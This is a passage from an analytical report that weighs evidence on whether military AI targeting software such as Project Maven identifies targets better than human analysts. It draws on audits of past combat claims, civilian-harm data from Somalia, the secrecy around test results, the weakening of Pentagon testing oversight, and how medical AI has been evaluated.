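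The Army's stated goals suggest that it would use much of the saved time to handle more targets. It wants units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At that rate, a 20-person cell would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's work for each decision. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious tractor, but not to investigate who lives in a house, unless somebody did that work beforehand.

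CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate from before or after its adoption. The public accuracy figures are old ones from the Army, which put Maven at 60%, below the analysts' 84%. The mapping agency says that models "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no number.

### The Patriot in 1991

Outsiders eventually checked some famous combat figures from the 1990s. The first was for the Patriot, an American air-defence missile used against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War. On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, official claims then fell in stages from 100% to 52%, and the Army had high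 confidence in only 25%.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked into how the Army arrived at an intermediate figure of 70%. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, told Congress that one of the two main sources for the figure was a spreadsheet an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself informed. In several entries, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

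The other source was a draft report on ground damage that covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It counted a warhead as destroyed by a Patriot unless somebody found damage, although some units had not looked for any. One engineer did the fieldwork, usually after soldiers had filled the craters and removed the debris. A photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

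The Army reported a higher success rate partly because it counted a Scud as defeated if its warhead was diverted outside the protected area, while the Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

Some of the error came from the Patriot's computer, which recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near the target's calculated position. The computer could not detect whether the missile had hit anything. The House committee found that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill, and that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots had flown at debris or false targets.

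GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in about 9% of Patriot engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16%. The 9% is a minimum and does not show that the other 91% missed.

The Army replied that it knew the Patriot had been operationally successful but had no scientific proof, because it had been fighting a war, not running a test range. *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1992) quotes a letter in which a Raytheon manager pointed out that Israel had stayed out of the war and that widespread civilian deaths had not occurred. The leading critic, Theodore Postol of MIT, had relied on television footage to argue that nearly all the missiles missed. In a separate review, GAO (1992) reported that experts did not consider such footage reliable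 evidence of hits or misses.

### The F-117's 80%

The F-117 was a stealth aircraft whose pilot guided bombs to their targets with a laser. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon reported that 1,634 of the 2,040 bombs F-117s dropped, or 80%, had hit. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared the claim with the F-117 unit's own database and found that about a third of the reported hits either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other records.

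The unit had loosened its definition of a hit in wartime. In training, a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aim point was a gross error, and a bomb without video counted as a miss. In the war, the unit counted a hit if the bomb had probably harmed the enemy. Its records list "hits" more than 150 metres from the aim point, and one is marked "Hit on wrong bunker". That remark matters most for comparing people and machines, because it means the unit counted a strike on something other than the chosen target as a success.

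If none of the doubtful hits counted, the rate would be about 55%, so GAO put the true figure between 55% and 80%. Pilots dropped no bomb on a quarter of the planned strikes, mostly because of bad weather, even though low cloud is much rarer over Iraq than over Korea or northern Europe. GAO also calculated the success rate with these strikes included, which lowered it to between 41% and 60%.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's finding, saying that it "corrects exaggerated information" in the Pentagon's earlier report to Congress, but called two in five bombs on target a "quantum leap" in accuracy. This understated the F-117's accuracy, because 41% was the hit rate per planned strike, and at least 55% of the bombs that pilots dropped had hit. GAO agreed that the F-117 may well have been the most accurate aircraft of the war.

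The Spokesman-Review reported that others objected to the broader study, saying advanced weapons had faced the toughest defences and so could not be compared with older ones. That is a fair criticism of GAO's rankings of aircraft, but it does not affect how many of the F-117's reported hits were supported by video.

### Tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its army out of Kosovo. Afterwards General Henry Shelton, the highest-ranking American officer, claimed that NATO had hit around 120 tanks, about 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery and mortar pieces, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*. NATO investigators then reviewed 1,955 missions in which pilots had claimed hits. In September 1999 the NATO commander, General Wesley Clark, presented lower totals of 93 tanks, 153 carriers and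 389 guns.

CBS News (1999) reported that the totals fell because pilots had hit some targets more than once and others were decoys. In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, a Yugoslav official said that troops fired their weapons and then replaced them with mock-ups before NATO's aircraft came back to bomb.

Investigators on the ground found evidence of only 26 of the 93 tanks. NATO based the other 67 on what it called "multiple sources". Twelve of the 26 were self-propelled guns, tracked artillery that can look like tanks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000). In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported the remaining 14 as the true total and accused the Air Force of suppressing a report.

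Clark had already argued, when he presented his totals in September 1999, that the Serbs had removed most of the evidence. The magazine, which the Air Force's support association publishes, argued that *Newsweek* had relied on a working draft and that NATO had required a second source for every success. Armies do recover damaged tanks, so Clark's explanation is plausible, but a missed shot also leaves no wreck. The evidence fits any number from 14 to 93, but it rules out the figure of seven given by a Yugoslav general, who had reason to undercount, as NATO had reason to overcount.

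### How far the old cases apply to AI

None of these weapons used modern recognition software, and most of the errors came from people overstating results. Pilots mistook decoys for guns, and analysts credited bombs with hits without having seen them land. The audits are therefore not evidence that AI identifies targets badly. They also don't show how much to discount other figures, because auditors and journalists examined weapons whose fame had already made their numbers controversial. Figures for less famous weapons may be more accurate.

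These cases are better evidence about institutions. In all three, officials published the first figure while the weapon or campaign was a source of pride, and corrections took between a few months and six years. The same armed forces now publish the figures for AI, often with a company that hopes to sell more of it.

The Patriot's "probable kill" is the closest parallel with AI because the machine recorded its own success. A recognition program that picked a target and then examined the wreck with the same model could log its own mistake as a confirmed kill, creating another circular label. An army can reduce this risk by having the wreck checked with a different sensor or by a person who has not seen the original label.

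Newer systems could also make auditing easier. The Patriot batteries in the Gulf carried no data recorders, whereas Maven Smart System can store damage assessments alongside the targets that soldiers selected. Auditors with access to those files could audit the system as GAO audited the F-117 using its database.

Inflated reports also distort any comparison between people and machines, in either direction. Suppose crews report that 80% of their strikes succeeded when the true figure is 60%, and independent testers find that a machine succeeds 70% of the time. The crews will look better than the machine, although they are worse. If the machine's maker instead claims 90% on a test range and an auditor cuts the crews' figure to 55%, the machine will look far better than the crews, though its real advantage may be smaller. For a fair comparison, the same outsiders have to score both, using the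 same definition of success and the same way of counting attempts.

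## Civilian harm before and after AI targeting was introduced

Another way to test the claim is to count deaths rather than score each identification. If AI makes targeting more accurate, wrongful deaths per strike should fall after an army adopts it, other things being equal.

The effect of AI targeting software on civilian harm is the difference between the harm that occurred with it and the harm that would have occurred in the same months without it. Nobody can observe the second, so a before-and-after comparison uses the earlier period as a substitute. This works only if nothing else that matters changed, which is rarely the case. The comparison is much more reliable if it includes a second group of strikes that went through the same changes but never had the software.

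Suppose deaths per 100 strikes rise from 40 to 50 in a country whose army introduces the software, and from 40 to 60 in a similar country whose army doesn't. Although deaths rose in the first country, the software seems to have prevented about ten per 100 strikes, because deaths would probably have risen to 60 without it.

### Somalia, 2015 to 2019

According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. The first three rows of this table come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is derived from the other three.

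| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

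Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is narrower than the headline suggests. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed to the rise, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, told the journalists that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny reports no response from the Pentagon. AFRICOM had disputed similar claims earlier. In 2019 it told Amnesty that intelligence it could not disclose contradicted the group's findings, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that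 AFRICOM also said al-Shabab had coerced some residents into making false claims.

AFRICOM's own count also can't show that Maven helped. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists only five civilian deaths that the United States has accepted since 2007, too few to reveal a change in either direction.

### How solid the two rates are

Airwars built its Somalia records from those of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that had tracked American strikes there for about nine years. When Airwars took over in 2019, it re-examined every event and added hundreds of sources, mostly Somali news outlets and social media posts. Airwars reported that the minimum estimate of civilian deaths since 2007 rose from 10 to 71. The total therefore depends heavily on how much material survives. Posts and photographs from 2019 were probably easier to find in 2019 than those from 2016, which would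 make civilian harm look worse in the later period.

The figures also seem to include weakly supported claims. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' Somalia page lists a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007, counting only incidents it grades as confirmed or "fair". The rest of the 104 presumably come from incidents with a single source or more than one possible attacker. Such claims could be more common in either period, so they might bias the comparison in either direction.

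The number of harmful strikes is also small. It rose from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). If the strikes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of harmful strikes would run from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so chance alone could have produced the increase.

The choice of baseline matters even more, because an analyst can get a rise or a fall by choosing the years. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports earlier Airwars totals for longer periods. From 2007 to 2016 there were 67 American actions and at least 59 civilian deaths, or 0.88 per action. In Donald Trump's first term there were 276 actions and at least 134 deaths, or 0.49 per action, a fall of almost half. This comparison is not a better test of Maven, because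 Trump's term includes most of a year before the software arrived, and the earlier attacks included naval bombardments and cruise missiles.

Counting friendly deaths as harm can also reverse the result. Shabibi mentions an American strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 friendly forces. They don't belong among the 25 civilian deaths, but better identification should prevent such mistakes. If all 22 are added, the earlier period has 47 wrongful deaths in 64 strikes, or 0.73 per strike, which is higher than the 0.52 after Maven arrived. A full comparison would also need any friendly deaths from the later period.

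### What else changed

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, then the special operations commander in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically" and that AFRICOM then carried out strikes it would have rejected before. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

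Looser rules should increase civilian deaths per strike, so they make Maven look worse than it was. But they explain less of the difference than they first seem to, because they were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period. Defense One (2019) cites a count by the think tank New America of 13 strikes and raids in 2016 and 38 in 2017, so at least half of the strikes before Maven may have taken place under the new rules. However, commanders needed time to use the new rules, so some of their effect would fall in the later period.

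In the same count, strikes rose most steeply before the software was introduced, so Maven can't have caused that rise. The yearly total nearly tripled in 2017, then grew by about a quarter in 2018, to 47.

Maven may have contributed to the later growth in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. If it did, the extra strikes are part of its effect, and looking only at deaths per strike would leave out the people they killed. If commanders would have ordered those strikes anyway, the larger total doesn't measure Maven's effect. The extra strikes could also have raised the number of deaths per strike, because an army that hits more targets usually has to accept ones it knows less about. The Nation's *Death From Above* quotes a Somali security official as saying there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes".

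A change in targets could raise or lower the rate of civilian harm. A strike on a remote camp is less likely to kill a passer-by than a strike on a car entering a village. American attacks in Somalia concentrated on the south and the area around Mogadishu in the early years and later spread to almost the whole country. Nobody has published a breakdown of strikes by type of target for the two periods.

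The date of Maven's arrival is also a poor guide to when troops began to use it. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, but later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles. The "after" period therefore includes an unknown number of strikes made without Maven, which dilute any effect it had, good or bad. If crews used it in one strike in four and it halved the harm in those, the overall rate would fall by an eighth, which is too small a change to detect in 153 strikes.

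These factors weaken the analysis as evidence against Maven, but they don't make it evidence in Maven's favour. If the software cut deaths per strike by a quarter, other factors must have raised them by about three-quarters, from 0.39 to 0.69. That is possible, given how few harmful strikes there were before Maven, but anyone who claims a reduction would have to show that it happened.

Supporters of AI targeting have so far argued mostly from single cases. Maven played no part in the Kabul strike of 2021, and a member of its team wrote that the ten victims would be alive if the project had reached drone cameras sooner. Another said of a friendly-fire incident in 2011 that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Both claims are guesses about what would have happened, and they cover only the mistakes that software might have prevented, not those it might have caused.

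### Later wars

Another possible source of evidence on outcomes is a night in February 2024 when American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said at the time that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later sent his family a letter of condolence.

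Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the strike. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Al-Rawi seems to have been a bystander, so his death may say little about whether the car was a correct target. The spokesperson's second answer matters more because it suggests that even the military may not have the records needed to compare strikes with and without AI.

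Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Hudson (2026), *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. That leaves few strikes made without Maven for comparison, and those were probably unusual in other ways. An earlier American air war would be a weak substitute because the enemy, the munitions and the places hit would be different.

A few strikes can also account for most of the civilian deaths in a count. The 157 people killed at the school in Minab are about twice the minimum number of civilian deaths that Airwars recorded in Somalia over the two years after Maven arrived. In the 2025 American campaign in Yemen, two strikes account for more than nine-tenths of the civilian deaths that the Pentagon accepts. The result of a before-and-after comparison could therefore depend on whether one such strike came before or after an army adopted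 new software.

Gaza has no usable "before" period. The army reportedly adopted Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and the bombing before then was intense and conducted under new rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) assessed the risks that Israel's automated tools pose to civilians, but did not measure how many deaths they caused or prevented.

The death toll in Gaza also depends very little on how well an army identifies its targets. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each aimed at one man, and each kills five bystanders on average. If 200 of the men are civilians whom the army mistook for fighters, 5,200 civilians die. Software that halved the mistakes would reduce the toll to 5,100, a drop of 2%. If commanders meanwhile accepted six bystander deaths per strike instead of five, the toll would rise to 6,100. An observer with only the totals would see many more deaths after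 the software arrived, even though it had halved the mistakes. Deaths could also fall after less accurate software arrived, if commanders tightened the limit on bystanders.

Somalia would be the natural place to repeat the analysis with a newer version of Maven. Strikes there have again risen sharply, from 48 in Joe Biden's whole term to at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). The targets also shifted towards the Islamic State's Somali branch in 2025 and back to al-Shabab in 2026. But *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, which leaves less official data for a new analysis.

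### Records that would allow a fair comparison

A sound comparison needs a record of every strike, including those that harmed nobody. The table uses invented figures to show why totals aren't enough. It gives the number of strikes that harmed civilians out of all strikes of each kind.

| Target | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in open country | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
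| Buildings in towns | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All strikes | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The software did better on both kinds of target, but its overall rate is nearly twice as high because the army used it mostly in towns. An analyst who matched strikes by type of target would see the improvement. But if the army struck so many more buildings because the software proposed them, the matched comparison leaves out the software's main effect on civilians, and the totals are the better guide.

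Matching strikes by target alone would not be enough. Each record would also have to include the rules in force, the munition, the number of people living nearby, and whether the crew had planned the strike or was reacting to events. It would need to include the software's name and version, because retraining changes the error rate, and what the software did. At Barisha, for instance, Maven reportedly found the van, but people judged it hostile.

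If investigators examine AI-assisted strikes more closely than other strikes, they will find more harm in them. The people who establish who died should therefore not know which strikes used the software.

Maven's rollout could have provided the missing comparison group. It reached more than 60 sites during 2018, presumably at different times. Researchers with the dates could have compared bases that already had it with similar bases that were still waiting, over the same months and under the same rules. Records of when operators switched it on would strengthen the comparison, but researchers would still need the date each base received it, because operators may have chosen to use it for the hardest cases.

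A targeting file could carry a notice that AI was used, similar to the standard one that the mapping agency NGA already attaches to AI-generated intelligence products. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and says that they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the bills on military AI that American senators introduced in 2026. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would create a repository of incidents in which autonomous weapons or military AI failed. Such a list can show engineers what to fix, but it can't give a failure rate because it leaves out the strikes that went as planned. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions, which could be used to count those strikes if they noted the software used.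 None of the Senate bills systematically requires the military to assess civilian harm that AI contributes to.

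## Secrecy and who is able to check

Better records would let the military compare strikes made with and without software, but outsiders could repeat the comparison only if the military let them see the records. Militaries classify most of the information needed for a fair test of targeting software, and companies treat much of the rest as trade secrets.

### What a checker would need

| Item | What a checker would use it for | Why its holder withholds it |
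|---|---|---|
| Test images and their labels | Scoring software and people on the same cases | They show how much detail a sensor can make out and which places it has watched |
| Error rates by condition | Predicting accuracy in a particular place or season | They show an enemy how to hide |
| Target lists, with the reason for each entry | Finding out whether a label was right | They could expose informants or warn people the army has not yet struck |
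| Strike logs | Counting the strikes that went well as well as the failures | They reveal tactics and could support legal claims against the army |
| Software version and settings | Knowing which software a score describes | They could expose the maker's methods or help an enemy find weaknesses |

The security case for secrecy is strong because an opponent can immediately use published failure conditions. An enemy that studies its own losses often can't tell whether software, an analyst or an informant found each vehicle. If it tried 20 kinds of cover on ten tanks each and most kinds failed, it could lose more than a hundred tanks before finding cover that works. With a published table of error rates by type of cover, it could identify that cover without those losses.

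Secrecy can protect civilians too. If an army announced that its software never flags ambulances or school buses, fighters would have a reason to travel in them.

Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, though it is weaker. A maker of recognition software may have spent years on labelled images and training methods that a rival could copy. The maker also chooses which outsiders to trust with its information. CSIS based part of its account of Maven Smart System on unpublished documents from Palantir, so other researchers cannot check those passages.

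Armies withhold some figures that would be of little use to an enemy. Knowing the share of ordinary cars that software wrongly flagged, or how analysts scored on the same pictures, would be little help in hiding a launcher. Officials also disclose some sensitive facts when it suits them. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore in June 2026, in a lawsuit over Elon Musk's company xAI, that the company's chatbot had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The number of those targets that were wrong is not public.

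### The people who run and build the software

The programme office sees the most evidence. According to CSIS, Maven began under the Pentagon's intelligence chief, and in 2022 the Biden administration split responsibility for it between the mapping agency NGA, which took over the computer vision, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the Maven Smart System licences. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of the whole platform move to the AI office within 30 days. He also made it a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for the platform and a related one in the 2027 financial year.

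Officials in that office can compare versions and read the error logs, but they are responsible for making the programme succeed. They have also become harder to identify. The office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that eleven days later the office's website named only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven Smart System. The office was still changing its website, so some of the gaps may be temporary.

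NGA has the imagery and the expertise to test computer vision properly. In September 2024 it launched a pilot scheme, called AGAIM, to accredit AI models that analyse imagery and maps. Accreditation evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models, and how robust those methods are (NGA, 2024). This could catch a team that tested on its own training images. But a team could pass without comparing its model with an analyst, so accreditation alone is not evidence that machines do better than people.

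The agency also has a stake in the work it is judging. MeriTalk's *NGA Launches New AI Accreditation Pilot* describes overseeing the development of Maven's computer vision as one of NGA's key missions. When NGA appointed Mark Munsell chief AI officer, it put him in charge of both its AI projects and the accreditation pilot.

More recently, NGA invited companies to submit their models to a 90-day validation. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that accredited firms could gain an advantage, which gives companies a reason to accept the scrutiny. But Maven's developers once revised their software every 90 days, and at that pace a new version would arrive just as the validation ended.

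### The Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is more independent. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had jammed in Vietnam. It judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he argued that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. Soldiers may indeed go without a better weapon while testers examine it.

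GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that reorganising the Pentagon's testing office had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. According to GAO figures in a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The fall in actual staff was smaller, because only 82 of the civilian posts were filled, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO also says several factors shortened the oversight list, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole reduction.

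Two other changes matter especially for AI. The office lost the support of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that held its raw test data, and its staff could not access those data for about two months. The staff also lost some of their access to the secure rooms used for work on secret programmes, which are almost the only places where targeting software can be checked.

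Maven's new status as a programme of record does not by itself bring it under this office, whose formal duties mainly concern the largest weapons purchases. Programmes on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route fall outside its formal mandate (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026), and only 15 of roughly 110 were on its list in February 2026. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly cover these and classified programmes.

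DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) discusses AI mainly as a challenge for testers. It calls for sustained investment in test facilities and notes that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario. It also says that surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload and fatigue, which can affect how carefully they check what the software proposes. The report has no entry for Maven Smart System among the department-wide or Army programmes, but it covers a year that ended before Maven became a programme of record.

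On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. POGO (2026), a Washington watchdog group, quotes the Pentagon's explanation that this was "a proactive measure designed to strengthen US operational security posture". 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the Pentagon feared enemies would use AI to exploit the data. That is a poor reason to hide reports that any foreign army could have saved years ago, though the fear is reasonable in principle, because software can combine thousands of harmless details into a useful picture. POGO could still open the files on 17 August and has since published copies.

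The law still requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of each report, so the removal affects the public more than Congress. It is now harder for outsiders to compare the office's past findings with what makers and officials claimed.

### Auditors, legislators and lawyers

GAO answers to Congress, so the Pentagon cannot cut its staff. Its audit of the F-117 shows what access to a military database can achieve, but it appeared six years after the war. GAO also cannot force the Pentagon to act. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons, and it says the department fully accepted seven. By August 2026 the department had addressed none of them, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

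The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but can publish unwelcome findings, as it did in 2026 about the abandoned platform for data on civilian harm. Like GAO, it usually examines a programme or an incident after the fact, so neither can replace a routine test of every new version.

Congressional committees can demand secret briefings and withhold money, but they may still not understand what they are shown. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says it is almost impossible to see how AI planning software reached a decision. Human planners with different expertise check one another, and an investigator can question them afterwards.

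The House's draft of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that helps choose targets. Just Security notes that the revised policy would have to make such software auditable. The Senate's draft would require tests in realistic conditions and a review before troops receive a system. Both drafts contain useful checks, but the results would go mainly to officials and legislators.

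Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a bill that would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but let the defence secretary waive the ban if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. The Senate's draft adopted the ban and dropped the waiver. This makes the ban stricter, but it also removes the only requirement in Slotkin's bill that the Pentagon show Congress how its software compared with people.

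A hearing in September 2026 did little to fill the gap, because its witnesses had never seen the test results and so could not disclose them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or a software company. The witnesses warned, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

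Lawyers provide another check. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of a weapon that recognises its own targets have to ask whether it can tell military objects from civilian ones, so they need its error rates. But the protocol does not require states to publish these reviews, and few do. The reviewers usually work for the government that wants the weapon and rely on test results from its engineers.

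It is also debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. If a state decides it does not, it can skip the legal review. A review of one version may also not hold for the next once the software is retrained. The Senate's draft would require an updated legal review, though only for American systems.

Neither the United States nor Israel is bound by the protocol, though the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons. Much of what Americans know about the F-117 or the strike at Barisha came from auditors' reports or files that NPR obtained in court, while what the public knows about Lavender's accuracy came from anonymous Israeli officers. Outside groups such as Human Rights Watch can document Israel's tools but cannot measure their error rates without the army's data.

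### Ways to check without publishing everything

A government could let outsiders with security clearance examine the software, read the strike logs and question the developers, then publish only their conclusion so that the details stay secret. But the department they examine usually grants their clearance and pays them. The Institute for Defense Analyses did much of this work for the test office until Hegseth's memo ended its support. A contract with Congress would reduce the conflict of interest, but readers would still have to trust the evaluators without seeing their evidence.

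A sealed test set protects the images better. An independent body keeps labelled images that no developer has seen, tests software and analysts on them, and publishes the scores. Allies could supply some of the images, for instance from the combat footage Ukraine shares with Britain.

A secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who can submit many versions will pick the one with the best score. Suppose 20 versions are all truly 90% accurate and each takes the same 400-image test. If their mistakes are independent, the best one will probably score about 93% by luck. The body that holds the images therefore has to limit attempts and replace old pictures. It also has to include civilian vehicles and recent enemy tricks, but nobody outside can confirm that it has included them.

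Summary error rates would give the public a number without telling an enemy which conditions cause the errors. They can still leak. Suppose an office publishes a sensitivity of 85% one year and 74% the next for the same software, and mentions that snowy pictures now make up a fifth of the test. If the other four-fifths have not changed, anyone can solve for the sensitivity in snow, *x*:

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × *x* = 74%, so *x* = 30%

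The office could avoid this by publishing only a comparison, for example that software raised half as many false alarms as analysts while finding the same share of targets. That would bear directly on whether machines identify targets better than people, but it would not show whether the software did much worse than people in one kind of place, such as a crowded town.

Delayed release lets the public find out whether officials described a version honestly, after the army has replaced it and its old failures are less useful to an enemy. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill applies a similar idea to Congress by allowing the Pentagon to postpone some notifications when immediate disclosure would endanger national security. But some weaknesses, such as a blurred camera, persist across versions, and the figures would arrive too late to inform a decision about the current software.

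Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to earn certification before they win a contract. Each would submit a standard "model card" that lists the tests performed, representative training data and known failure modes. This would give the military and Congress the same information while they can still refuse to buy. An enemy would want the list of failures most, so the full card would probably have to stay secret.

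### What secrecy does to the argument

A defence official who has read the results of a well-designed secret test may know that a machine identifies targets better than people do, and can reasonably act on that knowledge. A member of the public who hears only the official's statement has much weaker grounds for believing it, because the official might have made it even if it were false.

Suppose a listener starts with a 50% probability that the software is better than people. The listener thinks that officials would announce this 90% of the time if it were true. If it were false, they would still announce it 60% of the time, because they could choose an easy test or a loose definition. After hearing the announcement, the listener should raise the probability only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

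Now suppose that independent evaluators see every test and would publicly contradict a false statement, so that officials would make one only 5% of the time. The same announcement should then raise the probability to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, even though the listener has seen no more data. The cuts to the test office therefore matter even to people who never read its reports, because a weaker checker makes every official statement less informative.

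Secrecy limits the critics in the same way. An army's refusal to publish results does not show that its software performs badly, because it would have security reasons to hide good results too. The lack of published results is evidence against the software only to the extent that officials would have found a way to announce good ones, as they did with speed and the number of targets.

Secrecy is a harder problem between states. A delegation in Geneva that cites its country's secret tests to oppose a rule on human control is asking its rivals to accept evidence they cannot see. Allies might receive a private briefing, but the countries with the most reason to doubt the claim would not.

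Even officials with full access may not know whether machines identify targets better than people. By Katrina Manson's account, Maven's team had no baseline for human performance. If nobody has scored analysts and software on the same cases, declassifying every file would not settle the question.

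## What happened when medical AI claims were checked

Doctors have faced the same kind of claim for about a decade, and medical researchers publish many of their tests. *Radiologists versus Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* recounts that in 2017 researchers built a neural network that classified images of skin cancer about as well as 21 board-certified dermatologists. The software and the experts answered the same question and someone scored both, a test that Maven's team apparently never arranged.

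### From old cases to randomised trials

Medical researchers have four main ways to test such a claim. The later ones in this table cost more and leave less open.

| Test | What researchers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the software on old cases with known answers, often from the hospital that supplied the training data | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation | Run it on cases from an institution that had no part in building it | Whether it works on new patients, in the rush of a working ward |
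| Prospective study | Run it on patients as they arrive, before anyone knows the answers | Whether patients do better because of it |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets care with the software, then count what happens to everyone | Whether the result holds for other places and later versions |

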